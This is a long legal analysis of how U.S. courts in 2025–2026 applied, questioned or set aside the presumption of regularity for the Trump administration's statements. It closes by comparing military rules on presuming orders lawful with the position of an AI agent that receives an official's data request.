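Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump appointed in his first term, applied that test in October and found that he had failed it. Recent protests had been small and mostly quiet, and she called his determination "simply untethered to the facts". The government then brought in Guard members from California and Texas. Immergut said this was in "direct contravention" of her order and that she was deeply troubled, but she held no one in contempt.

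An appeals panel sided with the President later that month, but the full appeals court set the panel's decision aside. After a trial, Immergut issued a permanent injunction in November. According to Just Security, she found key federal testimony inconsistent, speculative and unreliable. Her ruling is strong evidence that a judge can defer heavily to the President and still disbelieve the government's claims. She accepted that the decision belonged to the President, then asked whether anything supported what he said about Portland.

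A parallel case about Chicago reached the Supreme Court first. The trial judge had found three government witnesses' perceptions unreliable and found that their statements reflected "a potential lack of candor". In December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Court refused to let the President deploy the Guard while the lawsuit continued. It did not decide whether the government's account of the protests was true. It read "regular forces" as probably meaning the standing military. On that reading, a president would first have to be unable to enforce the law with soldiers he could lawfully use for that purpose, and the government had not shown this. About a week later, Trump said he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

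Goodman complains that the Court treated the case as routine and gave no sign that it distrusted the administration. The order does omit any such sign, but the Court had little need to discuss trust, because whether a statute requires the President to consider the army first is a question of law, which the presumption does not cover. The ruling is therefore an important defeat for the President but adds very little to our understanding of the presumption. The Court came closer to the question of honesty in *Trump v. Cook* the following June.

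Judge Sara Ellis, also in Chicago, had more direct evidence. In her case about federal agents' use of force against protesters and journalists, the Border Patrol commander in charge "admitted that he lied". The government's own evidence contradicted its description of the unrest. Ellis wrote that this "calls into question everything that defendants say they are doing". An appeals court put her injunction on hold in November 2025 because it thought the terms were too broad.

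Many of the other rulings on facts concern immigrants who say the government is detaining them unlawfully. ProPublica reviewed hundreds of cases in which judges had criticized Justice Department lawyers. In one, government paperwork listed a 2009 marijuana conviction for a detainee who would have been four years old at the time. The government has also filed AI-generated statements that cited nonexistent case law. In Washington state, Judge Lauren King wrote that "numerous factual errors" and conflicting statements had overcome the presumption in the case before her. Judge Christine O'Hearn of New Jersey said she would no longer blindly accept the government's statements of fact unless someone with personal knowledge made them under oath.

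Errors like these may come from overwork rather than dishonesty. ProPublica reports that many experienced lawyers have left the department while immigration enforcement has produced a very large number of cases. But a judge who relies on the presumption assumes that somebody checked the file, and carelessness undermines that assumption as much as dishonesty does. This makes O'Hearn's remedy sensible, since it does not require her to decide why the file is wrong, and the government can satisfy it by finding someone who knows the facts.

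### Retaliation and pretext

The clearest refusal to apply the presumption came in one of Harvard University's lawsuits. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security revoked Harvard's permission to enroll foreign students, saying the university had not handed over records about them. In June the President issued a proclamation to keep new foreign students from entering the country to attend Harvard. The government presented these steps as ordinary enforcement and protection of national security. Harvard said the administration was punishing it for refusing demands about its hiring, admissions and teaching.

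Judge Allison Burroughs sided with Harvard in June. She found that the government was pursuing "an unconstitutional course of retaliatory conduct" and refused to apply the presumption to conduct that was "so unusual and therefore irregular on its face". In September she ruled in a separate case that a freeze on Harvard's research funding was also retaliatory and that the stated reasons for it were pretextual. The government appealed both rulings.

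In *Chemical Foundation*, a challenger needed clear evidence to overcome the presumption. Burroughs's phrase suggests that the conduct itself can supply that evidence if it is far enough from how the government normally behaves. This approach is attractive for anyone who cannot see internal documents, but new administrations often do unusual things that are lawful, and a rule against unusual conduct would favor whatever their predecessors did. Her ruling is persuasive largely because the evidence of retaliation was also strong. "Irregular on its face" would be a poor test on its own, whether for a judge or for an AI agent trained on an agency's past practice.

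In other cases the evidence of motive came from officials' own public statements. The Department of Education dismissed a large part of its workforce in 2025, and its lawyers told the court the purpose was efficiency. Officials had said publicly that they meant to close the department, which only Congress can do. Judge Myong Joun of Massachusetts blocked the layoffs, but in July 2025 the Supreme Court, without giving reasons, let them proceed while the case continued. In February 2026 Joun found that the government's explanation did not match the officials' public statements. He ordered the department to complete its official record and allowed the challengers a limited inquiry into the real reason for the layoffs.

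Just Security offers a plausible explanation for the number of such rulings. Officials used to keep bad motives out of the public record. Under this administration, senior figures, including the President, have often stated their aims openly, while the agencies carrying out their wishes give technical reasons. Challengers can compare the stated aims with the official reasons. Judges found retaliation this way in cases about executive orders against the law firms Jenner & Block, WilmerHale, Susman Godfrey and Perkins Coie.

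An agency that gives a contrived reason for an action may get another chance to justify it, as the Commerce Department did with the census. But if the real reason is retaliation for protected speech, the government usually loses, because the action generally violates the First Amendment whatever other explanation the agency offers.

### Prosecutors and grand juries

Before 2025, criminal defendants found the presumption especially hard to rebut, as *Armstrong* shows. One of the earliest signs of a change came from Zia Faruqui, a magistrate judge in Washington and former federal prosecutor. Magistrate judges handle the early stages of criminal cases, and district judges can review their decisions. When the government asked to keep an order in a criminal case secret indefinitely, Faruqui refused to defer to it. "Trust that had been earned over generations has been lost in weeks", he wrote,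 citing problems in several other cases. In a September 2025 order, he questioned whether prosecutors were still following the Justice Department's manual on when to bring charges, because they had dismissed an unprecedented number of cases in the previous ten days.

Faruqui's other opinion that month concerned a grand jury, the group of citizens that decides whether the evidence justifies a charge. Prosecutors had failed to get an indictment from a federal grand jury, so they got one from a grand jury in the city's local court and brought it to the federal court. Faruqui complained that "the irregular is now the regular" and called what the prosecutors did "unseemly", if not unlawful.

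The government asked the court's chief judge, Boasberg, to overrule Faruqui, and he did, holding that the law allowed prosecutors to use the local grand jury. Boasberg had found probable cause for contempt in *J.G.G.* seven months earlier, so his ruling is hard to attribute to hostility or loyalty. Faruqui had treated a permissible procedure as suspicious because it was unusual, and a test based on unusualness invites that mistake.

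A magistrate judge in Virginia raised similar doubts in the prosecution of James Comey, the former FBI director. There were two inconsistent versions of the indictment, and the prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan, had a disputed role before the grand jury. In November 2025 the magistrate judge wrote that these events "call into question the presumption of regularity generally associated with grand jury proceedings". Courts have long presumed that people who act in a public office hold it properly, but later that month another judge examined Halligan's appointment and dismissed the charges because it was invalid. The government appealed.

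Two judges appointed by Republican presidents added their criticism in 2026. After two American citizens died during immigration raids in Minnesota and the state's political leaders clashed publicly with the administration, it sent those leaders a series of subpoenas. In June, Judge Patrick Schiltz, a George W. Bush appointee who once worked for Justice Antonin Scalia, rejected the government's "spurious claims" and wrote that it was abusing the presumption of regularity. He wrote that conducting a criminal investigation to harass political opponents, or to force them to take official action, is a "blatantly unlawful and unethical use" of the grand jury.

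In May, Judge Mary McElroy blocked a Justice Department subpoena for patients' medical records from a Rhode Island hospital that treated transgender children. She wrote that the department had withheld information, and found that it had wrongly presented the investigation as one run from Texas and falsely claimed that the hospital had not communicated with it. She later referred the lawyers for possible discipline. ProPublica correctly describes her as a Trump appointee, but President Obama had nominated her first, so her ruling is weaker evidence of a change among conservative judges than the label suggests.

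McElroy quoted Judge Mustafa Kasubhai of Oregon, who had written in *United States v. Oregon* in February 2026 that the presumption under which the Justice Department could be "taken at its word" about its intentions "no longer holds". The department had sued Oregon for its full list of registered voters, including driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers. It promised to protect the data and to use them only to check that the state kept its list properly. Kasubhai dismissed the lawsuit. He thought a court should test the promise against what officials had said publicly about their plans for the data.

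Of these cases, Kasubhai's is the closest to the example of the tax agency's 40,000 names. An agency wanted personal data, gave a purpose that sounded proper, and asked others to trust that it was the real one. The official's request in the tax example might also state a lawful purpose. An agent would then find no grounds for doubt in the request itself, but it might find some in the news.

Judges can also rely on a false statement before anyone has a chance to object. In October 2026 the government obtained a warrant to search the Washington home of Representative Ilhan Omar. It had told the magistrate judge that the House of Representatives' top lawyer agreed that a constitutional privilege for members of Congress did not cover a private home. After the papers became public in November, the lawyer called the government's statement "categorically false". According to Vance, the government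 filed a correction within hours and apologized for an "inadvertent misunderstanding". The error may have been innocent, but the government did not correct it until the lawyer, the only person who could contradict it, had seen the papers.

### The Justice Department's reply

The department denies that its lawyers have behaved badly. Its spokesperson, Kiersten Pels, told ProPublica that the lawyers are dedicated public servants who represent the United States with integrity, and that the department stands behind their good faith. She said Faruqui "was wrong on the law" and had a long record of "editorializing from the bench". In the September 2026 argument over Boasberg's inquiry, the government's lawyer said that the department always advises officials to comply with court orders and that officials had complied with this one. The department has filed a misconduct complaint against Boasberg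 over his public comments. Trump has called for Boasberg's impeachment, and Chief Justice Roberts publicly rejected that demand.

The government can fairly cite its record in the higher courts. An appeals court vacated the contempt finding in *J.G.G.*, the chief judge overruled Faruqui, and the Supreme Court let the Education Department proceed with its layoffs. Justice Thomas had warned in the census case about judges who already distrust an administration. Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge, told ProPublica that the dispute now feels more like a "political conflict" between two branches than the courts' normal work.

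In most of these reversals, however, the higher courts decided which court could hear a case, whether an order was clear enough to support a criminal charge, or what should happen while an appeal continued. They did not find that the government had told the truth. Partisanship does not explain the pattern well either. Republican presidents appointed Immergut, Smith and Schiltz, as well as two other judges who recently ruled for immigration detainees. James Patrick Hanlon, a Trump appointee in Indiana, ordered the release of the president of a Milwaukee Islamic organization, although the government had invoked the presumption to defend his arrest. Michael Barrett, a Bush appointee in Ohio, found that a detainee had overcome the presumption because the government had no reasonable argument that the man would flee.

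### Counting the cases

Just Security publishes the most detailed count, now in its fifth edition. The count sorts court rulings and judges' remarks since January 20, 2025 into three categories. Goodman gave newer totals for two of those categories in July 2026.

| Category | September 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance with court orders | 16 | 20 | 26 | 34 |
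| Distrust of government information | over 35 | over 40 | over 60 | over 90 |
| Arbitrary and capricious action | 52 | 58 | 68 | not given |

A separate Just Security count, covering petitions by immigration detainees, lists over 700 cases of noncompliance. According to Goodman, many of the 34 cases in the main count involve flagrant or deliberate disobedience, but some have more innocent causes, such as one department failing to pass an order on to another.

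Adding the three categories together would not give the number of refusals to apply the presumption, because most findings that an agency acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way are not refusals. A judge can believe every fact an agency states, accept that its reasons are sincere, and still find that it ignored an important problem or changed course without explanation. The presumption does not cover that judgment, as Kranz noted for the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Courts made such findings against every recent administration. The category does show that the criticism is not confined to Democratic appointees, since eight of its 68 entries in November 2025 came from five judges whom Trump appointed.

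The other two categories are more relevant, but they also need careful reading. *J.G.G.* appears in both. Some entries record a formal finding after a hearing, while others record only a judge's remark expressing concern. The count includes rulings that higher courts later vacated, though it notes their later history. It omits some material, such as criticism of charging decisions that do not fit its categories and misconduct that never came before a judge. The paper takes no position on how far the presumption should normally reach, but it argues that this administration has forfeited the presumption's full protection.

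ProPublica used a narrower test and found more than 40 cases, up to July 2026, in which judges explicitly mentioned the presumption while criticizing the department's lawyers. Its count is a better measure of how often the doctrine itself came into question. But ProPublica started from cases in which judges had criticized the government, so it would have missed cases in which a judge applied the presumption without complaint. About half of its cases came from places such as Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where many challenges to Trump's policies end up and where Democratic appointees often hear them.

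Neither count measures the share of judges who have stopped trusting the government. Measuring that would require a sample of all the cases in which the government asked a court to take its word, including the routine ones that nobody reports. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants judges to reconsider the presumption in every Justice Department case, but it described their skepticism as case by case and said most judges still accepted the department's assertions at face value.

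## Whether an administration can lose the presumption altogether

A challenger rebuts the presumption of regularity with evidence about the act in dispute, and the government still gets the presumption in its next case. Forfeiture would last longer, because a court would stop presuming regularity based on how officials had behaved in other cases, before anyone produced evidence about this one. If the tax agency's AI agent found a memo showing that the request for 40,000 addresses was improper, the memo would rebut the presumption for that request. The requesting agency would have forfeited the presumption if the agent no longer presumed any of its requests lawful because several earlier ones had been unlawful.

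If a court found that an administration had forfeited the presumption, the government would have to prove what it said, as other litigants do. The court would not have to assume that the government was lying.

### Judge Friedman's opinion

Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a Clinton appointee, raised the possibility that an administration could forfeit the presumption in *Federal Education Association v. Trump* in August 2025. In March, President Trump had signed an executive order that took collective bargaining rights from about two-thirds of the federal workforce. The law lets a president exclude an agency from collective bargaining if he determines that national security or similar work is one of its primary functions and that bargaining there would be inconsistent with national security. The order covered the Defense Department, but also the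 Environmental Protection Agency and the National Science Foundation. Three unions sued on behalf of staff at the Defense Department's schools for military families. The government argued that the schools had a national security function because they help the military recruit and keep personnel.

Friedman found that the unions had rebutted the presumption with clear evidence, a standard he placed between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". The administration's statements conflicted with Congress's conclusion that collective bargaining serves the public interest. The White House had complained in a fact sheet that certain unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda", which Friedman took as a sign of retaliation. Guidance from the government's personnel office also suggested that the order served policy goals unrelated to security.

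The government wanted the judge to review only the exclusion of the Defense Department, and he conceded that the unions might have trouble winning if he did. He reviewed the whole order instead, partly because the evidence of improper motives affected every exclusion in it. He would not presume that the President had considered each agency separately. Evidence about a single order can therefore rebut the presumption for dozens of agencies at once, as it did here.

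Friedman then quoted more than two dozen critical remarks from other judges and wrote that in six months the President "may have forfeited the right to such a presumption of regularity". He did not need this sentence to decide the case, because he had already found the presumption rebutted. The list also supports it less than its length suggests, because many of the remarks are about bad legal arguments, as when one judge called the order on birthright citizenship "blatantly unconstitutional", and officials can be badly wrong about the law while telling the truth about the facts. The finding that officials had willfully defied orders in the Abrego Garcia case is much better evidence. Courthouse News reported that Friedman went further in another of the union cases, saying from the bench that the President is not entitled to the presumption.

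The government appealed and asked for a stay, an order suspending Friedman's injunction during the appeal. A divided D.C. Circuit panel refused in September 2025 in *Federal Education Association v. Trump*. The court had granted stays in two earlier cases in which Friedman blocked parts of the same executive order, but this time the panel found that the government had barely tried to show that bargaining with teachers would cause irreparable harm. The panel assumed without deciding that the government would win on the law, and its order did not mention the presumption. Judge Florence Pan wrote separately that the President had probably exceeded his authority.

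In December 2025 Friedman put the case on hold until the appeals court ruled, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Federal Education Association v. Trump*, still listed it as on hold in July 2026. In September, Wagner (2026) reported in *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts’ court on Trump’s union EOs* that the unions were still disputing whether they had to take their complaints to a federal labor board before going to court.

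In February 2026, a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out another judge's injunction because the executive order "discloses no retaliatory animus on its face", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Voids Order Restoring Federal Union Contracts* (2026). The court ruled for the government again in June, as HRD's *Appeals court lets Trump strip collective bargaining from security agencies* describes. Friedman had found the animus in the fact sheet, not in the text of the order, so the result depends heavily on how far a judge is willing to look beyond the official document.

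### The argument for forfeiture

The argument starts from the claim that the presumption rests on a record of proper conduct. Friedman wrote that generations of officials had "validated" it by giving courts little reason to doubt that they were doing their duty. Jack Goldsmith, a conservative law professor quoted in Democracy Docket's *The Courts Must Stop Presuming Donald Trump is a Regular President*, similarly said that much of American law depends on courts thinking they can trust a president to obey orders and tell the truth in court.

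This is only partly right as history. The Supreme Court was already presuming that public officers acted correctly in 1816, when the federal government was 27 years old and had little record to rely on. Other reasons for the presumption, such as the oath of office and respect between the branches, do not depend on past conduct. The argument that the presumption saves time is more vulnerable to a bad record, because a presumption that is often wrong does not save much time.

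The next premise is that the record has changed. The disobeyed orders and false statements since January 2025 support it, but the misconduct is not spread evenly across the government. The federal government has about two million civilian employees, and many of the worst cases come from immigration enforcement or from disputes in which the White House took a close interest. A false statement by a deportation officer is poor evidence about a soil scientist at the Agriculture Department, though it is better evidence about the Justice Department, whose lawyers represent both employees in court.

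The conclusion is that the presumption should change too, but someone who accepts both premises could stop well short of abolishing it. Suppose a judge thinks that one in 100 government statements of a certain kind is false, then sees a document that is ten times as likely to turn up if a particular statement is false as if it is true. The chance that the statement is false rises to about 9 percent. If the judge had started by thinking that one in ten was false, the same document would raise the chance to about 53 percent. A judge who started at one in ten would still give the government some benefit of the doubt, but would need less evidence to withdraw it.

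This arithmetic fairly describes many of the rulings since 2025, though judges do not actually do it. They mention the government's conduct elsewhere as a reason to look harder, then decide on the evidence in front of them. Even people who use the word "forfeited" may mean something similar. In *The Legal System Should Not Give Trump the Benefit of the Doubt*, the legal commentator Dennie (2025) argued that Trump had forfeited any presumption he ever had, but she advised courts to be skeptical when the administration invokes it.

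### Objections to forfeiture

Gavoor and Platt rejected forfeiture of the presumption in October 2021, when commentators were discussing it in relation to the first Trump administration. They thought no principle could limit forfeiture without politicizing the courts. They also pointed out that nobody had explained what an administration would have to show to regain the presumption, or how long that would take. In their view, irregular conduct should matter only in the case where it occurred, because judges decide particular disputes and do not supervise the government in general.

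They have a good point about earning the presumption back. Friedman did not say what would restore it, and it is hard to see what he could have said. It is unclear whether a year without a contempt finding, or a new attorney general, would be enough. Just Security suggests that a later administration that followed the old norms might regain the presumption, but that it could also return slowly and in a weaker form. That is a prediction about how judges will feel, which is roughly what Gavoor and Platt were worried about.

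Gavoor and Platt's argument that courts should keep each case separate is less convincing. Courts let lawyers question a witness about past dishonesty, because someone who has lied before is more likely to be lying now. If the same officials gave a false account of one deportation flight, a judge should be able to consider that when they describe the next one. Gavoor and Platt were also writing before the events of 2025, and judges then had much less past misconduct to consider. Their argument is stronger when different people in a different agency committed the past misconduct.

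A dispute over Judge Boasberg soon provided an example of the worry about politicization. In March 2025, at a closed meeting of the federal courts' policymaking body, he reported that some colleagues feared the administration would disregard court rulings and cause a constitutional crisis. Within days he was handling the Alien Enemies Act case. In July the Justice Department filed a misconduct complaint against him. According to Dennie, the department argued that courts "must begin from a presumption of regularity" and that Boasberg had turned that presumption "on its head" by predicting noncompliance.

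The department read the doctrine very broadly. A presumption applies to the evidence in a lawsuit, not to what judges expect of the government or say to each other about it. Jeffrey Sutton, the chief judge of the federal appeals court in Cincinnati and a George W. Bush appointee, dismissed the complaint in December 2025. He noted that the department had not supplied the document it cited as proof of the remarks, and concluded that the remarks would not have been misconduct anyway. The dismissal settled very little about the presumption, but the episode shows how far apart the department and some judges were. The department treated doubt about its compliance as an ethical offense while other judges were saying openly that they could no longer trust it.

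Andrew Mergen, who spent 33 years as a Justice Department lawyer and now teaches at Harvard Law School, defends the presumption in the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’*. He gives the example of an agency that approves a rocket base and submits the file behind its decision. Courts assume the file is complete unless a challenger has some evidence that it isn't. Without the presumption, he says, courts would spend their time on such details. Mergen also says that most career civil servants are honest, and recalls judges and clerks telling him that they read the government's brief first because they expected it to be truthful.

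Mergen worries most that distrust will spread from the prominent cases to the "boring" ones, which make up most of the department's work. This is a strong argument against a forfeiture that covers the whole government. It gives a judge little reason to believe a particular official, because a lawyer's reputation for candor is useful to courts only while it is accurate, and Mergen does not claim that it gives more. He treats the doubts about the government's honesty in the Abrego Garcia case as a related but bigger problem than the presumption, and he blames the administration, not the judges, for the damage.

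Kranz would protect routine cases by having courts look at how an agency made the decision in dispute. If the process had the features of well-functioning government, the decision would earn the presumption, and if it lacked them, a court would have grounds for suspicion. She proposed this partly because the circumstances that overcome the presumption were poorly defined, and because some courts were setting it aside without naming it. An agency that handled a permit through its normal process would keep the presumption even if the White House had misled a judge the same week. The agency would also know how to regain trust after a bad decision, which Gavoor and Platt found missing from the case for forfeiture.

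Requiring a judge to examine an agency's process before applying the presumption is somewhat circular, because the agency's account of that process is one of the main things the presumption requires courts to accept. A judge who examines it first has already given up part of the presumption. This is tolerable when signs of a careless process are visible from outside, such as when an agency skips a public comment period or reverses its scientists without explanation. It is a worse problem when the only evidence of a careful process is the agency's own statement that it was careful.

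### The Supreme Court in *Trump v. Cook*

The Supreme Court had a chance to address the matter in June 2026. Lisa Cook is a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, which helps set American interest rates. Governors serve for 14 years unless the President removes them "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was removing Cook, citing a federal housing official's allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Critics suspected he wanted an excuse to replace her. Cook sued, and the lower courts kept her in office while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to let Trump remove her in the meantime.

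Solicitor General John Sauer relied heavily on the presumption of regularity when the justices heard the case in January. He called it one of the strongest traditions in the Court's work and said that from *Martin v. Mott* (1827) to *Trump v. Hawaii*, the 2018 travel ban case, the justices had consistently declined to examine a president's motives. Justice Kavanaugh was not persuaded. He worried that officials who could not admit to firing a governor over policy would search for "something, anything, about this person" and cite it as the cause, and that no court could review it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Presumption of Regularity Returns to SCOTUS*, a commentary on the argument, sided with Sauer. It warned that it would be very dangerous for the Court to accept that Trump is not entitled to the presumption, and argued that an elected president already answers to the public for a firing.

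The government lost *Trump v. Cook* (2026) in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority that included Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices, held that courts may review whether a president had cause to remove a Federal Reserve governor. Congress could have let presidents remove governors at will, or barred courts from reviewing the decision, but it had done neither. This partly answers Sauer's use of *Mott*, which concerned a decision that Congress had left to the President alone.

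Roberts then wrote that "cause" is a substantial threshold that depends at least partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's job. He said the key issue is whether the stated cause truly implies unfitness or "simply represents an effort to secure" a "more congenial" replacement. He repeated the census case's warning against judicial "naiveté". He added that without such limits, any misstep "could provide a ready pretext for a Governor's removal".

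The Court decided the case on a narrower ground. The statute entitled Cook to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before her removal, and the President's social media post gave her neither. An exchange of written arguments might have been enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court did not address the facts of the alleged fraud and left the lower courts to decide whether the President could remove her. The justices' questions at argument had not predicted their votes well. Roberts had doubted that a hearing would achieve much, since Cook could say only that she had made an innocent mistake. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had suggested that giving her a hearing would not be a big deal, but she dissented because she thought the Court was answering hard questions it did not need to reach.

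Kavanaugh's concurrence stressed that the majority was only settling some ground rules. One of them was that courts may "assess the validity and sufficiency" of the grounds a president gives for a removal.

Justice Thomas disagreed with that. He thought the statute required only "a cause", and that the alleged fraud was one. Quoting *Chemical Foundation*, he wrote that precedent required the Court to presume the validity of the President's reasons and the facts behind them. But in *Chemical Foundation* (1926), the Court refused to review the reasons for the patent sales at all, under a statute that left those reasons to the President. That gave challengers no chance to rebut the reasons, which a presumption would have allowed. *Chemical Foundation* is therefore a good precedent when Congress has left a decision to the President's judgment, but a weaker one when Congress has limited the reasons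 for which a president may act. Thomas and Roberts differed mainly over which kind of statute this was.

### Two readings of *Cook*

Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* argues for the broad reading, that the Court turned against the presumption. Since the census decision, lower courts and scholars have treated the "naiveté" sentence as a counterweight to the presumption. That decision applied the Administrative Procedure Act to a cabinet department, and *Cook* applied the same idea to the President himself. Sauer had asked the Court to apply the presumption, but it did not, and Thomas objected to this in his dissent.

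Just Security prefers the broad reading but also sets out a narrower one, on which the Court only defined "cause" strictly and told judges to check carefully whether the President had met the definition, without inviting them to investigate his motives. The narrower reading is stronger than Just Security allows. The passage about pretext did not decide the case, and Roberts tied the high threshold to the Federal Reserve's history and its need to appear independent. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held that Congress generally cannot restrict a president's power to fire the heads of executive agencies. A president who can fire someone without a reason does not need a pretext, so the passage will apply to few other removals. Still, judges would find it difficult to decide whether a stated cause is "simply" an effort to get a friendlier governor without asking why the President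 acted.

On either reading, *Cook* limits what any president can ask a court to presume when Congress has restricted the grounds for an action. It does not decide whether an administration can forfeit the presumption by behaving badly. Roberts did not rely on the administration's record in other cases, and his test would apply equally to a president whom every judge trusted. Kavanaugh and Sauer had argued about a hypothetical future president.

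The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule accepts the broad reading but deplores it. In The New Digest's *Cooking Up A Mess*, he objects that the census case interpreted a statute that does not bind the President, and that Roberts extended it to presidents with hardly any explanation. The Court also did not settle whether the requirement of a "strong showing" of bad faith, which protects ordinary officials from questioning, also protects a president or whether a higher standard applies. Nor did it settle whether a judge may demand internal White House communications. Vermeule expects some trial judges to misuse the freedom this gives them.

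He also gives a political reason for keeping the presumption. He compares it to a nonaggression pact between the branches, arguing that if judges can dismiss a president's reasons as pretextual, a president could dismiss a judge's ruling in the same way. He finds the idea in the 1941 *Morgan* decision, in which the Supreme Court compared questioning a cabinet secretary to questioning a judge about a ruling.

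Vermeule's practical questions are hard to answer from the opinion and will cause trouble. The nonaggression argument is weaker, because a president who thinks a judge has ruled in bad faith can appeal, as this administration has done often and with some success. The pact also binds both sides, as Judge Wilkinson's remark about reciprocal respect implies, and a government that has already ignored court orders is badly placed to invoke it.

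The Court has not expressly abolished the presumption or said that this administration has lost it. Just Security acknowledges that the Court has consistently granted the administration interim relief, letting contested policies take effect while lawsuits continue, even when challengers claimed that the government was acting irregularly. The Congressional Research Service notes that in earlier removal cases the Court let the President keep members of two labor and employment boards and a trade commissioner out of office during their lawsuits, but refused to let him do the same to the head of the Copyright Office. Many of these orders contain little or no reasoning. They show that a majority often thinks the government should get its way in the meantime, but they are weak evidence of whether the justices believe what officials tell them.

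Lower courts have continued to consider the question without clearer guidance. On July 6, a week after *Cook*, a federal judge in Ohio quoted the "naiveté" sentence and wrote that the administration's actions "have called into question" whether it had forfeited the presumption, according to Just Security. Like Friedman eleven months earlier, the judge did not go as far as saying that it had.

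## How soldiers and officials are told to treat orders

Judges usually apply the presumption of regularity after an official has acted. They have a written record, lawyers on both sides, and weeks or months to decide, and a higher court can correct them. A subordinate has to decide whether to obey an order before anything happens, usually alone and often with little to go on except the order itself. If a judge wrongly presumes that an order was lawful, somebody loses a lawsuit they should have won, but a subordinate who makes the same mistake carries out an illegal act.

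An AI agent that receives an instruction is in the subordinate's position. At the tax agency, nobody argues on behalf of the 40,000 people whose addresses the official wants, and nobody can fully take the addresses back once the agent has sent them. The rules for subordinates therefore fit the agent's situation more closely than the court cases do. The U.S. military's rules are unusually detailed because its members can go to prison for disobeying.

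### The inference of lawfulness

Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the President's rules for military trials, an order to carry out a military duty or act "may be inferred to be lawful", and subordinates who disobey it risk punishment. The inference does not cover "a patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime". The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints the current text. To be lawful, an order must come from someone with authority to give it, relate to a military duty, and be consistent with the recipient's legal rights. The maximum penalty for willfully disobeying a superior officer is five years' confinement, or death in wartime.

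Another rule gives soldiers a defense to a criminal charge if they acted on orders, unless they knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lieutenant William Calley tried this defense after his platoon killed unarmed villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, in 1968. He testified that his captain had ordered the men to kill every living thing there. The defense failed, as Ghiotto's *(Un)lawful Orders* recounts, and an appeals judge wrote that even the most ignorant person in the Army would have to know that such killings were illegal. One of Calley's men had refused to take part, and another had refused to hand over his weapon.

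Together, the two rules produce these results:

| The order was | A soldier who obeyed | A soldier who disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Acted lawfully | Committed a crime, even if sincerely mistaken |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Has a defense, unless the soldier knew | Goes free if the military judge agrees that it was unlawful |
| Obviously unlawful | Has no defense | Committed no crime |

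A soldier who is unsure about an order is safer obeying it. The defense of obedience to orders will usually protect a soldier if the order later proves unlawful, but one who disobeys risks conviction unless a judge agrees that the order was unlawful. Ghiotto adds that disobedience can end a career even without a trial. He quotes an 1867 ruling on the "wide middle ground" between plainly legal and plainly illegal orders, where legality may depend on circumstances a subordinate cannot be expected to know.

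The request for addresses falls in this middle ground. Willfully disclosing tax information without legal authority is a federal crime, but someone told to match some names could not tell from the instruction that the authority was missing. An exception for patently illegal orders, like the European test for grave and obvious defects, would rarely stop such a request.

The Manual's inference is a rule for the court that tries someone for disobedience. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual contains a version for subordinates, who do not have to "screen the orders of superiors for questionable points of legality" and may presume that orders are lawful "absent specific knowledge to the contrary". This wording suits an AI agent better, since an agent can't be court-martialed. But it is unclear what counts as specific knowledge. If the agent found a memo in which an agency lawyer called the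 disclosure illegal, it would know the lawyer's opinion, which might be wrong.

### *United States v. New*

Michael New was an Army medic whose unit was due to join a United Nations peacekeeping force in Macedonia in 1995. The Army ordered the unit to wear UN insignia, including a blue beret and a shoulder patch. At his commanders' suggestion, New wrote a statement of his position, in which he said he could not judge whether the order was legal because he did not "understand the legal basis" for it. His sergeants, company commander and battalion commander all talked to him, and the battalion commander briefed the whole unit on why the mission was legal. New then reported for duty in his ordinary uniform. Two hours later a superior gave him another chance to comply, and he refused again. A court-martial sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge.

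New appealed, and the case reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces as *United States v. New* (2001). He argued that the insignia violated Army uniform regulations and that the deployment was illegal, because President Clinton had misrepresented it to Congress and had not complied with the statute on American participation in the UN. The court upheld his conviction. It held that New had the burden of showing that the order was unlawful, and that his evidence had not overcome the presumption of lawfulness. His own interpretation of the law was no defense, and a soldier may not disobey an order merely because he believes it is palpably illegal. The court did not decide whether the deployment was legal. It agreed with the trial judge that this was a political question, which courts leave to the President and Congress.

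The judges disagreed about who should decide whether an order is lawful. New wanted the decision to go to the panel, the service members who act as a jury in a court-martial. The majority held that lawfulness is a question of law for the military judge. If panels decided it, one might acquit and another convict over the same order, and no appeals court could resolve the difference. Judge Sullivan thought the question belonged to the panel, but he agreed that the order was lawful and the conviction should stand. In *United States v. Deisher* (2005), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces found that a trial judge was wrong to leave an order's legality to the panel. Military courts still rely on *New*; the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals did so in *United States v. Hayes* (2025).

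New had done much of what a subordinate who doubts an order should do. He raised his concern early, put it in writing and listened to the answers, although he never told his superiors about the supposed conflict with the uniform regulations. None of this gave him a right to act on his own conclusion. Under the ruling, soldiers may also have to carry out an order whose lawfulness depends on a question no court will answer. An AI agent that followed this rule would ask its questions, receive an official's assurance, and then carry out the instruction.

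### Australia and Germany

Similarly, under Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, people who obey an unlawful order commit no service offense if they "did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to have known," that it was unlawful. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, explains that subordinates may presume an order lawful if it comes from a superior acting within his or her professional competence and nothing about it is clearly illegal. They must also ask for clarification of an ambiguous order and, if they get no answer, stay within the laws of armed conflict.

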